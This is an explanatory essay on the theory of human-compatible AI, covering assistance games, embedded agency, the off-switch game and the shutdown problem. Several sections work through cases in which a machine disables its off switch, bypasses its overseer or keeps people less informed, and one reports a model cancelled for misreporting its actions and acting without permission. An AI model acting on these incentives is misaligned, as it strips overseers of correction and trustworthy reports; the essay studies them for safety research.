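# The Theoretical Foundations of Human-Compatible AI: Probability, Logic, Decision Theory and Game Theory

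## What is human-compatible AI, and why might it need new theory?

Human-compatible AI is a research programme that aims to build machines that further people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. It developed at the University of California, Berkeley, around the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) there in 2016 and wrote *Human Compatible* (2019). CHAI's publications range from human-robot cooperation to the mathematics of rational choice.

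The mathematical side of the programme draws on probability theory, logic, decision theory and game theory. Each supplies part of the usual account of a rational agent, meaning anything that takes in observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. But each also relies on assumptions that fail when the agent is a program running inside the world it is trying to change.

### The standard model and Russell's alternative

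Most AI research has followed what *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) calls the standard model, in which people define an objective and the machine tries to achieve it. A route planner is given a destination and the travel time for each stretch of road, and finds the fastest route. A reinforcement-learning system, which learns from numerical rewards, is given a rule for assigning them and learns to maximise their total. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, by choosing a cost function to minimise or a measure of welfare to maximise.

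This works well in a laboratory. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) recounts, in Ukrainian, an example Russell gave in an October 2026 interview. If a robot can only roll around the lab, its designers can tell it to go to the lift and foresee nearly everything that might follow. A machine with more actions open to it has more ways to follow an instruction literally without doing what was intended. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food and family. His argument assumes that the machine is very competent, that people cannot state their wishes completely and correctly, and that such a machine will act early to stop anyone from interfering with its goal. It does not require the machine to become conscious or invent goals of its own.

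The argument for new theory depends on the claim that nobody can write the objective down correctly. CHAI treats this as settled, stating on its *Research* page that "any initial formal specification of human values is bound to be wrong".

In Russell's alternative, the machine has to further people's objective without knowing what it is. It learns about the objective from what people do, including what they request, command and leave alone. The uncertainty makes a difference when the machine can learn more. Suppose a heating system thinks its owner is equally likely to want a warm house or a low bill. If it can never find out which, it may as well average the two wishes and treat the average as a fixed goal, as in the standard model. But when it can learn more, it may do better to ask before changing the temperature. Russell and his colleagues have made this precise as the assistance game,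 in which a person and a machine share one payoff that only the person knows.

Shortly before the October interview, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model due for release that month. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. "I think it's about time," Russell said of the cancellation in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to InternetUA, he also said that he first used the term "alignment" in 2014 and now regrets it. People take it to mean a machine that matches them perfectly and knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He also objected to treating alignment as something engineers do once before leaving the system to run.

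Russell's programme never depended on perfect knowledge of the objective, so the headline does not mark a retreat from it. The programme is meant to produce machines that are safe even before they have learned the objective. The Astra episode is weaker support for Russell than it looks. A machine too sure of its instructions would be expected to act without permission, but other faults in training could produce the same behaviour, and Pearl's article does not give the cause.

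In the same interview, Russell rejected a proposal from Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted compulsory government certification of AI systems before release, as with passenger aircraft. Aircraft makers can calculate the load on a wing before building it, but nobody has a comparable theory for highly capable AI systems.

### The case for foundational work

CHAI made a case for such a theory at the start, in its 2016 reading list, the *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*. One of the list's fourteen categories is "Foundational Work", and the introduction to that category gives three reasons for it. First, people who want to reason about highly capable systems before those systems exist have nothing to observe, so they must work from a theoretical model. Second, theoretical results can reduce the reliance on trial and error, which matters where tests are difficult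 or expensive to carry out safely. Third, probability theory and game theory helped to produce current AI methods, so further foundations might help with human-compatible AI in particular.

These reasons differ in strength. The first is close to undeniable, because even an informal prediction about an unbuilt machine assumes something about how it will choose. The second depends on how dangerous the tests are. OpenAI built and tested GPT-6.1 Astra, disliked the results and withheld it, so trial and error worked in that case. The last reason is only a hope, and is worded as one ("it is possible that"). The later section on real systems discusses how well the reasons have held up.

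The compilers gave their top rating in this category to only one entry, a 2016 paper on logical induction, which is a way of reasoning well about mathematics with limited computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced that paper and much of the other work on the list. Researchers often call this kind of work agent foundations.

### The textbook agent

Russell traces the kind of agent that these researchers want to improve on back to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and not about ends. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld proposed acting to maximise the expected value of the outcome, which is the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the worth of an outcome to the person concerned. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms, including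 transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. They proved that an agent whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if it had a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and maximised the expected value of that number.

Such an agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it gives to the various hypotheses before it sees any evidence. When evidence e comes in, it revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes' rule:

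P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h | e) is the probability of h given e. The agent then scores each action a by its expected utility, the sum over all outcomes o of probability times utility, and takes the action with the highest score:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

A driverless taxi, for example, must choose a route for a passenger with a flight to catch. The motorway gets the passenger there early unless there is a jam, which has a prior probability of 0.2 and would make them miss the flight. The back roads are slower but always get them there in time. If arriving early is worth 100, arriving later but in time is worth 70 and missing the flight is worth 0, the motorway has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80 and the back roads have a value of 70, so the taxi takes the motorway.

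Now suppose the taxi receives a traffic warning. Such warnings go out on 90% of jammed days and 10% of clear ones, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a jam rises to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 0.69. The motorway is now worth only about 31, so the taxi switches to the back roads.

A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action for every history of observations, such as "motorway unless there is a warning". Under this policy, the day is clear and no warning comes with probability 0.72 (utility 100), a warning comes with probability 0.26 (70), and the taxi drives into a jam without warning with probability 0.02 (0). The policy's expected utility is therefore 90.2, compared with 80 for always taking the motorway.

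Everything in the example is uncertain except the numbers 100, 70 and 0, and Russell objects to treating those as known. In the 1980s, AI researchers accepted that a machine must be uncertain about the state of the world and the effects of its actions, but they still assumed that it knows the objective perfectly.

Logic adds rules for drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are, which make it possible to prove how a program will behave without running it. Decision theory adds an account of what it means to compare actions when only one will happen. Game theory adds other agents. Each agent's best choice depends on what the others do, so a rational player may have to act at random to keep the others from predicting its move.

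### Four false assumptions

In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI use two characters to explain what is wrong with the textbook agent. Alexei, who represents that agent, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy, who represents every machine that anyone will ever build, lives inside the world she is trying to change.

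AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, is the mathematical ideal of an agent like Alexei. Its prior covers every environment that a computer program could generate, with more weight on shorter programs, and it chooses the action with the highest expected reward under that prior. No computer could run AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, because they are made of different stuff from their world, and they call agents like Emmy embedded. They list four differences. Emmy has no clean channels for input and output, she is smaller than her world, she can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything else. The entries below restate these differences as false assumptions, sorted by the theory that each one causes problems for.

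1. *The agent stands outside its world.* This troubles decision theory. Choosing the best action means having a function that turns each action into a result, and then picking the input with the best output. Alexei has one, with button presses going in and pixels coming out. Emmy's choice is just another fact about the world that contains her. If she is certain that she will take the motorway, then the back roads have probability zero, and the usual formula for what would happen on them divides zero by zero. The world can also get at her. AIXI's policy is fixed, as *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, and no event in its environment can overwrite it. The same is not true of a program on a hard disk.

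2. *The agent can hold the whole world in its head.* This troubles probability theory. Bayes' rule only moves belief around among the hypotheses that the agent started with, so the standard guarantees tend to assume realizability: the true world is one of them. A bigger memory does not help, because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, as large as the agent itself. Without realizability an agent's beliefs can swing back and forth forever. Human-compatible AI inherits the problem. The machine in an assistance game starts with a prior over what the person might want, and the proof that it will not leave the person worse off, as Russell acknowledges, needs assumptions about what that prior covers.

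3. *The agent knows all the consequences of what it knows.* Here the trouble lies between probability and logic. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an ideal reasoner who knows the rules of chess already knows how a perfectly played game ends. A real machine has to act on calculations it has not finished. Logic tells it what follows from what, but not how much to believe a statement that it has neither proved nor refuted. More computing power would not close the gap, since by a consequence of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem no computable set of probabilities can agree with everything that a sufficiently rich mathematical theory implies. The assumption also hides the problem of trusting a cleverer successor: an agent that knew all consequences could work out the successor's every move in advance.

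4. *Nobody can read or copy the agent.* This troubles game theory, and decision theory with it. Textbook players watch one another's moves and guess at the thinking behind them, but a program's thinking is there for anyone with access to the code. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard, and an interviewer who can read the applicant's source code. A standing readiness to steal costs the applicant the job before it has stolen anything. Copies are just as awkward, since it is unclear whether Emmy, facing the same choice as an exact duplicate, should count herself as deciding for one of them or for both. Bill Hibbard had warned in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that real agents are open to spying and manipulation by their environment. He cited work by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in which agents that choose unpredictably can earn more reward than deterministic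 ones.

The four problems are connected. A world much larger than the agent can also contain copies of it. Because Emmy is made of parts, she can rebuild herself, perhaps with different goals, or create a subprogram to earn money for her and find that it pursues nothing else.

Demski and Garrabrant partly accept the argument that every useful theory idealises and that a real machine need only approximate the textbook agent. They do not fault AIXI for being impossible to run, and they think it sheds light on whatever part of a real agent's reasoning is roughly Bayesian. But they argue that an embedded agent faces further problems of a different kind, which an approximation of AIXI would not solve either. For example, a person choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill takes the ten, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect intelligent machines to get stuck there. They are concerned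 that a formal reasoner with full knowledge of itself can get stuck, and that nobody can say exactly what people do differently.

Even simple questions in this area have long gone unanswered. The most obvious way to put AIXI inside its world is to have it predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. Researchers had usually assumed this fails, according to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, but as late as 2025 nobody seemed to have analysed it in detail.

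## How should a machine act when it does not know what people want?

Russell and his colleagues answer this question with the assistance game, which they defined formally in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The game's best strategies can include asking, teaching and giving way, though no rule requires them. Whether a real machine would behave this way depends on its prior, on how well people judge their own interests, and on who else is involved.

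### The assistance game

An assistance game between a person H and a machine R consists of:

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set of actions for each player, A_H and A_R;
- a transition rule T, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of a parameter θ, which encodes what the person wants;
- a reward function r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which gives the payoff at each step;
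- a distribution P₀ over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The starting state and θ, which describes what the person wants, are drawn at random from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions and receive the same reward. The best pair of policies maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards, Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_H, a_R; θ). The machine takes its prior over θ from P₀ and updates it by Bayes' rule as the person acts.

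The assistance game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone behave and infers which reward function the behaviour maximises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two faults in using that method alone. First, a robot that copies the reward function of someone who wants coffee will try to get coffee for itself. The assistance game avoids this by making the robot's goal to maximise the person's reward. Second, the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching, and making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it.

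Their example of teaching involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the machine then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Working alone, they would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a machine that sees two staples will infer a strong preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. If the person makes one of each instead, the machine will make 50 of each, which adds 4.1 to the value of its items and takes only 0.02 from the value of the person's.

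In the best joint plan, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 and 0.55). At the lower boundary, 92 staples are worth as much as 51 of each item, so 92(1 − θ) = 51. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. Sensible users therefore violate the assumption behind ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot had less regret after demonstrations meant to teach than after expert ones. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy it is compared with. The expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teacher also passed through other good areas.

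Asking a person a question takes time, but it is worthwhile when the answer could change what the machine does. Deferring is a special case of asking, in which the machine proposes a plan and lets the person decide whether the plan goes ahead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the two-player problem of finding the best pair of policies reduces to planning by a single agent that cannot see the whole state. The problem is still hard, but easier than it looks, because the machine needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the whole history of play. The reduction assumes that both players agreed on their policies before the person learned θ. Real people make no such agreement, and the proof does not show how a person and a machine would arrive at matching policies on their own.

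### The off-switch game

The smallest interesting assistance game has a machine that can disable its own off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the machine three options. It can act at once, bypassing the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The person knows which, and the machine does not. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the person never makes a mistake, waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, because the person stops the action whenever it would be harmful. The machine therefore waits, and it has no reason to disable the switch.

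Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any belief the machine might have about the action's value U, provided that the person chooses rationally. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 70% chance of being good, with a value of 10, and a 30% chance of being bad, with a value of −10. If it acts immediately, it expects 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits for a person who will allow the action only if it is good, it expects 7, so waiting is better by 3. With such a person, the advantage of waiting is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a machine that is 99% sure the action is good should wait, though it expects only 9.9 from waiting and 9.8 from acting.

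The result depends on the person's decision being linked to the action's value. If lightning made the decision instead, and was as likely to stop a good action as a bad one, the value of waiting would lie between those of acting and switching off, so waiting could never be better than both.

People make mistakes, so suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 10 × e = 7 − 10e, which beats acting only when e is below 0.3. More generally, if the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e, so waiting is better when e < 1 − p. When the stakes are equal, a machine inclined to act therefore defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

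Real mistakes are probably less evenly spread than this, since people err more often when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by setting the probability that the person approves to 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a noisier person. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows that in this model, if the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the machine waits exactly when |μ| is at most σ²/(2β). With β = 1 and σ = 2, it waits for any mean between −2 and 2. Halving σ shrinks the range to between −0.5 and 0.5.

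### Does deference fade as the machine learns?

The formulas support an objection that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. As the machine learns what the person wants, it becomes surer of its plans and has less to gain by waiting. At 70% confidence it defers to anyone who errs less than 30% of the time, but at 99% it defers only to someone who errs less than 1% of the time. If the person errs 5% of the time, the 70% confident machine waits, because it expects a payoff of 6.5 from waiting and 4 from acting. The 99% confident machine acts, because it expects 9.4 from waiting and 9.8 from acting. Once the machine has taken in all the evidence it can get, it learns almost nothing new from the person's objection.

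The reply is that a machine that really is right 99% of the time should go ahead, because the person does better that way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it would be irresponsible, for example, to give a big red off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car. They also point out that a machine that knew someone's preferences exactly could still benefit from that person's advice, because the person might know a fact that the machine lacks and foresee a disaster that it is heading for.

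This answers the objection only if the machine's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 99% sure an action is good, but such actions are good only half the time. Acting then yields 0 on average, while waiting for a person who errs 5% of the time would yield 4.5. The machine still calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting, so it acts. People most need an off switch when the machine is wrong about how reliable it is, and deference based on uncertainty is weakest in that case.

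Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the machine in their game can learn about the objective only from the person's decision about the switch. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide whether to act. Suppose the machine that is 70% sure could study the person's records and then judge the action correctly 95% of the time, while the person's answers are right 90% of the time. Disabling the switch and studying the records would be worth 6.5, compared with 6 for waiting. Deference can therefore fail before the machine has learned anything, if it expects to learn more reliably from another source.

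Deliberately keeping a machine uncertain makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the person did best when the machine was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff between a machine so sure that it overrides a person it thinks irrational and one so unsure that it keeps stopping to ask. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty. Uncertainty does not guarantee this, however, so some researchers have looked for designs that accept shutdown without relying on it. The next section covers that work.

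### Who chooses the prior?

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a machine may stop deferring to a person if the answers it hears could be wrong. In one example, a digital assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always right, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But Rob might mishear Alice, or Alice might lie or deceive herself. If the answer Rob hears is wrong with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, and Rob does better to book without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, Rob can be confident enough to stop deferring.

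The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an ideal agent expect to do worse, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared deferring to receiving such information. Neth shows that the comparison fails once answers can be wrong. Rob can then value hearing Alice's answer and still refuse to defer to it. At an error rate of 2%, hearing her answer and then deciding is worth exactly 40, because Rob will book regardless of what she says, while deferring to her is worth slightly less than 40.

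Not every machine will value listening to people. Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst case, and an agent that follows one may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also too slow for large problems, so a real machine would have to approximate it and could not be certain of updating correctly.

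Neth's main criticism is that if signals can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on its prior over objectives, which may be just as hard to write down correctly as the objective itself. This is a good criticism, but a mistaken prior is less of a problem than a mistaken fixed objective, because evidence can correct the prior. It can do so only if the prior gives some probability to what the person actually wants, which is the realizability assumption again.

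How fast evidence corrects a bad prior depends on how the machine interprets what people do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot building one of two shapes out of blocks. After two blocks, the first shape needs the next block at the side, while the second shape allows it at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people build efficiently expects someone who wanted the second shape to put the block there half the time. If it gave the first shape a probability b beforehand, it now gives it 2b / (1 + b). Starting from b = 0.3, this is only 0.46, so the robot finishes the second shape. Putting the block on top would have been worse, because that rules out the first shape. If the robot initially gives the second shape a probability above two-thirds, nothing the person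 does in that round can prevent the robot from building it.

The remedy is for the robot to assume that the person is trying to inform it. A person who wanted the second shape could have made that clear by building on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a robot that reads actions this way identifies the goal in a single step. Reading actions this way also makes the robot more corrigible, meaning more disposed to accept being corrected, changed or switched off. The proof applies to people who teach as the robot expects. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac suggest that such a robot responds better even to people who teach differently, though earlier researchers worried that it would be more sensitive to a wrong model of the user.

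### Mistakes or preferences?

To use the rule e < 1 − p, a machine has to know how often the person makes mistakes. But whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the person wants, which is what the machine is trying to find out. If someone leaves their queen undefended at chess, they may want to win and have overlooked the threat, or they may be letting a child beat them.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. They split behaviour into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. Any behaviour fits a perfect planner with some reward function R. It also fits a planner that always chooses the worst action by its reward function, paired with −R, and a planner that ignores reward and just produces that behaviour.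 More observation cannot distinguish these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour in every situation. Scientists usually break such ties by preferring the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this does not help, since these three are about as simple as any that fit. The true explanation may well be more complicated, because it has to include the quirks of human psychology.

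The off-switch game shows why this matters. Suppose a person has rejected 38% of many similar proposals, each of which was worth either +10 or −10. At least three accounts fit that record equally well, and each recommends a different choice for the next proposal:

| Account of the person | Share of proposals that are good | Error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
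| Never wrong | 0.62 | 0 | 2.4 | 6.2 | Wait |
| Often wrong | 0.90 | 0.35 | 8.0 | 5.5 | Act |
| Always wrong | 0.38 | 1 | −2.4 | −6.2 | Switch off |

Asking the person which account is right does not solve the problem, because the answer is more behaviour for the machine to interpret. The machine has to start with some assumption that behaviour cannot supply, such as that people who press a stop button usually want the machine to stop. People constantly make assumptions like this about one another, and these mostly work well enough. A machine might still learn what people want, but the theorem shows that somebody has to tell it how people's actions depart from what they want, and that watching people for longer will not make up for a bad account.

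### What the machine knows and the person does not

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and find that the best plan can then have the machine act without consulting the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the machine knows whether the deletion code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and the payoffs for running the code are:

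| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. They do better if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Waiting then signals that the code is modern. The person blocks the crash on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

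When the person knows everything the machine knows, there is always a best plan in which the machine always defers. But Garber and colleagues found that moving closer to that situation can make the machine defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, showing the person the full version number instead of only its first digit raises the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3 but makes the machine defer less often. Letting the machine send messages can also make it defer less. In some games, adding one possible message changes the machine from always deferring to almost never deferring.

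These machines bypass the person for the person's own good, so an observer cannot tell a helpful machine from a harmful one by whether it defers. Garber and colleagues also describe a less benign case, in which the person decides without considering what the machine's decision to wait implies. Having more information can then lead that person to make worse decisions, which gives even a helpful machine a reason to keep them less informed.

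### Several machines

Agrawal and colleagues add a second machine. A firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by its own machine, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, the firm divides its budget between them, and the result is worth 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each machine expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but chooses noisily, with β = 1.

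Each machine would defer to the manager if the other were off, because its estimate of 0.48 is just under the limit of 0.5, and it expects 0.49 from waiting. When both are running, a machine that waits also risks the manager approving only the other campaign. If both wait, the first machine expects 0.39, but it can get 0.41 by launching its campaign without asking. Once it does, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. In the only stable outcome without randomisation, both machines bypass the manager, and each expects to do worse than if both had waited.

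Agrawal and colleagues prove that deference carries over from one machine to many when the value of their combined actions is the sum of the separate values. They also prove that small departures from this condition can break the result. Their advertising example is very close to the limit and requires two machines that know they disagree about the same facts. However, they report the same failure under many other ways of combining values, and the values of real actions are seldom additive.

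### Several people

Most machines affect more than one person, and people want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) points out that this gives people a reason to mislead the machine. If it maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, anyone who exaggerates their own gets more weight in its decisions. Well-known impossibility theorems about voting also apply. The paper studies a game in which people first choose among options for themselves, and the machine learns from their choices. To mislead it, a person has to choose a worse option for themselves, which discourages some of the lying.

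People also hold different beliefs. According to a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, a plan for several people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) showed that fixed weights are inefficient when the people disagree about the facts, meaning that some other plan would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. When each person judges a plan by their own beliefs, an efficient, or Pareto optimal, plan has to shift weight over time towards whoever predicted the machine's observations better. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) develops this idea further.

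Suppose Ann gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1, and they start with equal weights. For each observation o, the plan multiplies each person's weight w by the probability they gave it, and then chooses the action a that maximises

w_Ann × P_Ann(o) × U_Ann(a) + w_Bob × P_Bob(o) × U_Bob(a)

If it rains, Ann's weight goes from 0.5 to 0.45 and Bob's from 0.5 to 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1 in Ann's favour. If it stays dry, the ratio is 9 to 1 in Bob's favour. Both would agree to this beforehand. If the machine has one cake to give away, splitting it evenly gives each of them half. If Ann instead gets the whole cake when it rains and Bob gets it when it stays dry, each can expect 0.9 of a cake on average, by their own estimates.

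In effect, Ann and Bob have made a bet, and the loser will regret it. If Ann won on three such days, she would have 729 times Bob's weight. The theorem is sound, but it defines efficiency by what people believe at the start. Someone who agreed to the plan because of bad information, or who never knew they were betting their influence over the machine, would have a fair complaint later.

### Building an assistant in Minecraft

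Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only in toy settings with perhaps ten or twenty possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person and an assistant build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, and only the person can see the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for each wrong one. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any one time.

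An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, built nothing useful. The simulated person it was helping needed 203 actions, compared with 200 when working alone. Laidlaw and colleagues think the rewards were too noisy for the assistant to learn to guess the person's plan and act on its guesses at the same time. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it stopped placing them.

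AssistanceZero separates the two tasks. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and can evaluate who is winning. An assistant is not given the person's goal or next action, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both and searches using the predictions. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and cut the person's actions to 158.

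The method also needs a realistic simulated person to train with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight simulated people. Those that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly. Those that only imitated people predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors piled up. A combination of imitation and planning worked best. Laidlaw and colleagues used this simulation to compare their assistant with two others. One predicts the person's next action, much as a code-completion tool does. The other is the same predictor after further training to copy an expert human assistant, a step that resembles an early stage in training chatbots.

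| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Copies an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that when someone corrected it by breaking one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other misplaced blocks itself.

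This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a useful scale, which had been in serious doubt. It is weaker evidence about safety. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so its prior was close to correct. Every goal was a definite arrangement of blocks, and the assistant had nothing to gain by resisting correction. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare the assistant with one trained by full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, because that method is hard to apply to the task.

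### Language models

Laidlaw and colleagues sketched how to do the same with a language model. The actions are chat messages, and the hidden goal is a written description of a task. One model plays the user, and another judges at the end whether the assistant has done the task. An assistant that fooled the user would still get a low score from the judge, and one that was unsure of the goal would have a reason to ask about it.

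*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) puts much of this into practice with a method called REVOIR. It defines a conversational assistance game in which the user's hidden intent is a piece of text and the assistant can either talk or act. The assistant values a question by how much the answer is likely to improve what it does next. It needs a model of the user to predict answers, and in the experiments this is a language model prompted to behave like someone with a given intent.

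Other research focuses only on asking questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) scores a question by how much it should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the user's goal, because models without such a signal tend to ask safe, generic questions. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) uses conversations between models to train them to ask more or less often depending on the penalty for asking.

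The value of a question still depends on how well the machine predicts the answer. A language model that plays the user clearly states a definite intent, because someone has written that intent into the prompt. Many real users start with only a rough idea of what they want and work it out as they go.

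## Can an agent be built that accepts correction whatever its goals?

A machine in an assistance game defers because it is unsure what people want, so it may stop deferring once it becomes sure. Other researchers have looked for an agent that accepts correction even when its goal is fixed and wrong. Their designs meet some of the requirements, usually by giving up others, and several proofs show why meeting them all is hard.

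### The shutdown problem

The simplest correction is to switch the machine off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered programmers who have one utility function, U_N, for the agent's normal work and another, U_S, that rewards shutting down. U_N may contain mistakes. The problem is to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button;
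2. has no incentive to prevent the press;
3. has no incentive to cause the press;
4. builds sub-agents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise does its normal work as well as it can.

The paper's full definition of corrigibility also requires the agent not to deceive or manipulate its programmers. The agent should also tend to repair a broken shutdown button, or at least tell them about it.

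Suppose that finishing a task is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 0, and the programmers will press the shutdown button with probability 0.4. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.6 × 10 = 6. If disabling the button lowers the value of the outcome by 1, the agent expects 10 − 1 = 9 from disabling it, so it does. It would do so for any reduction below 4.

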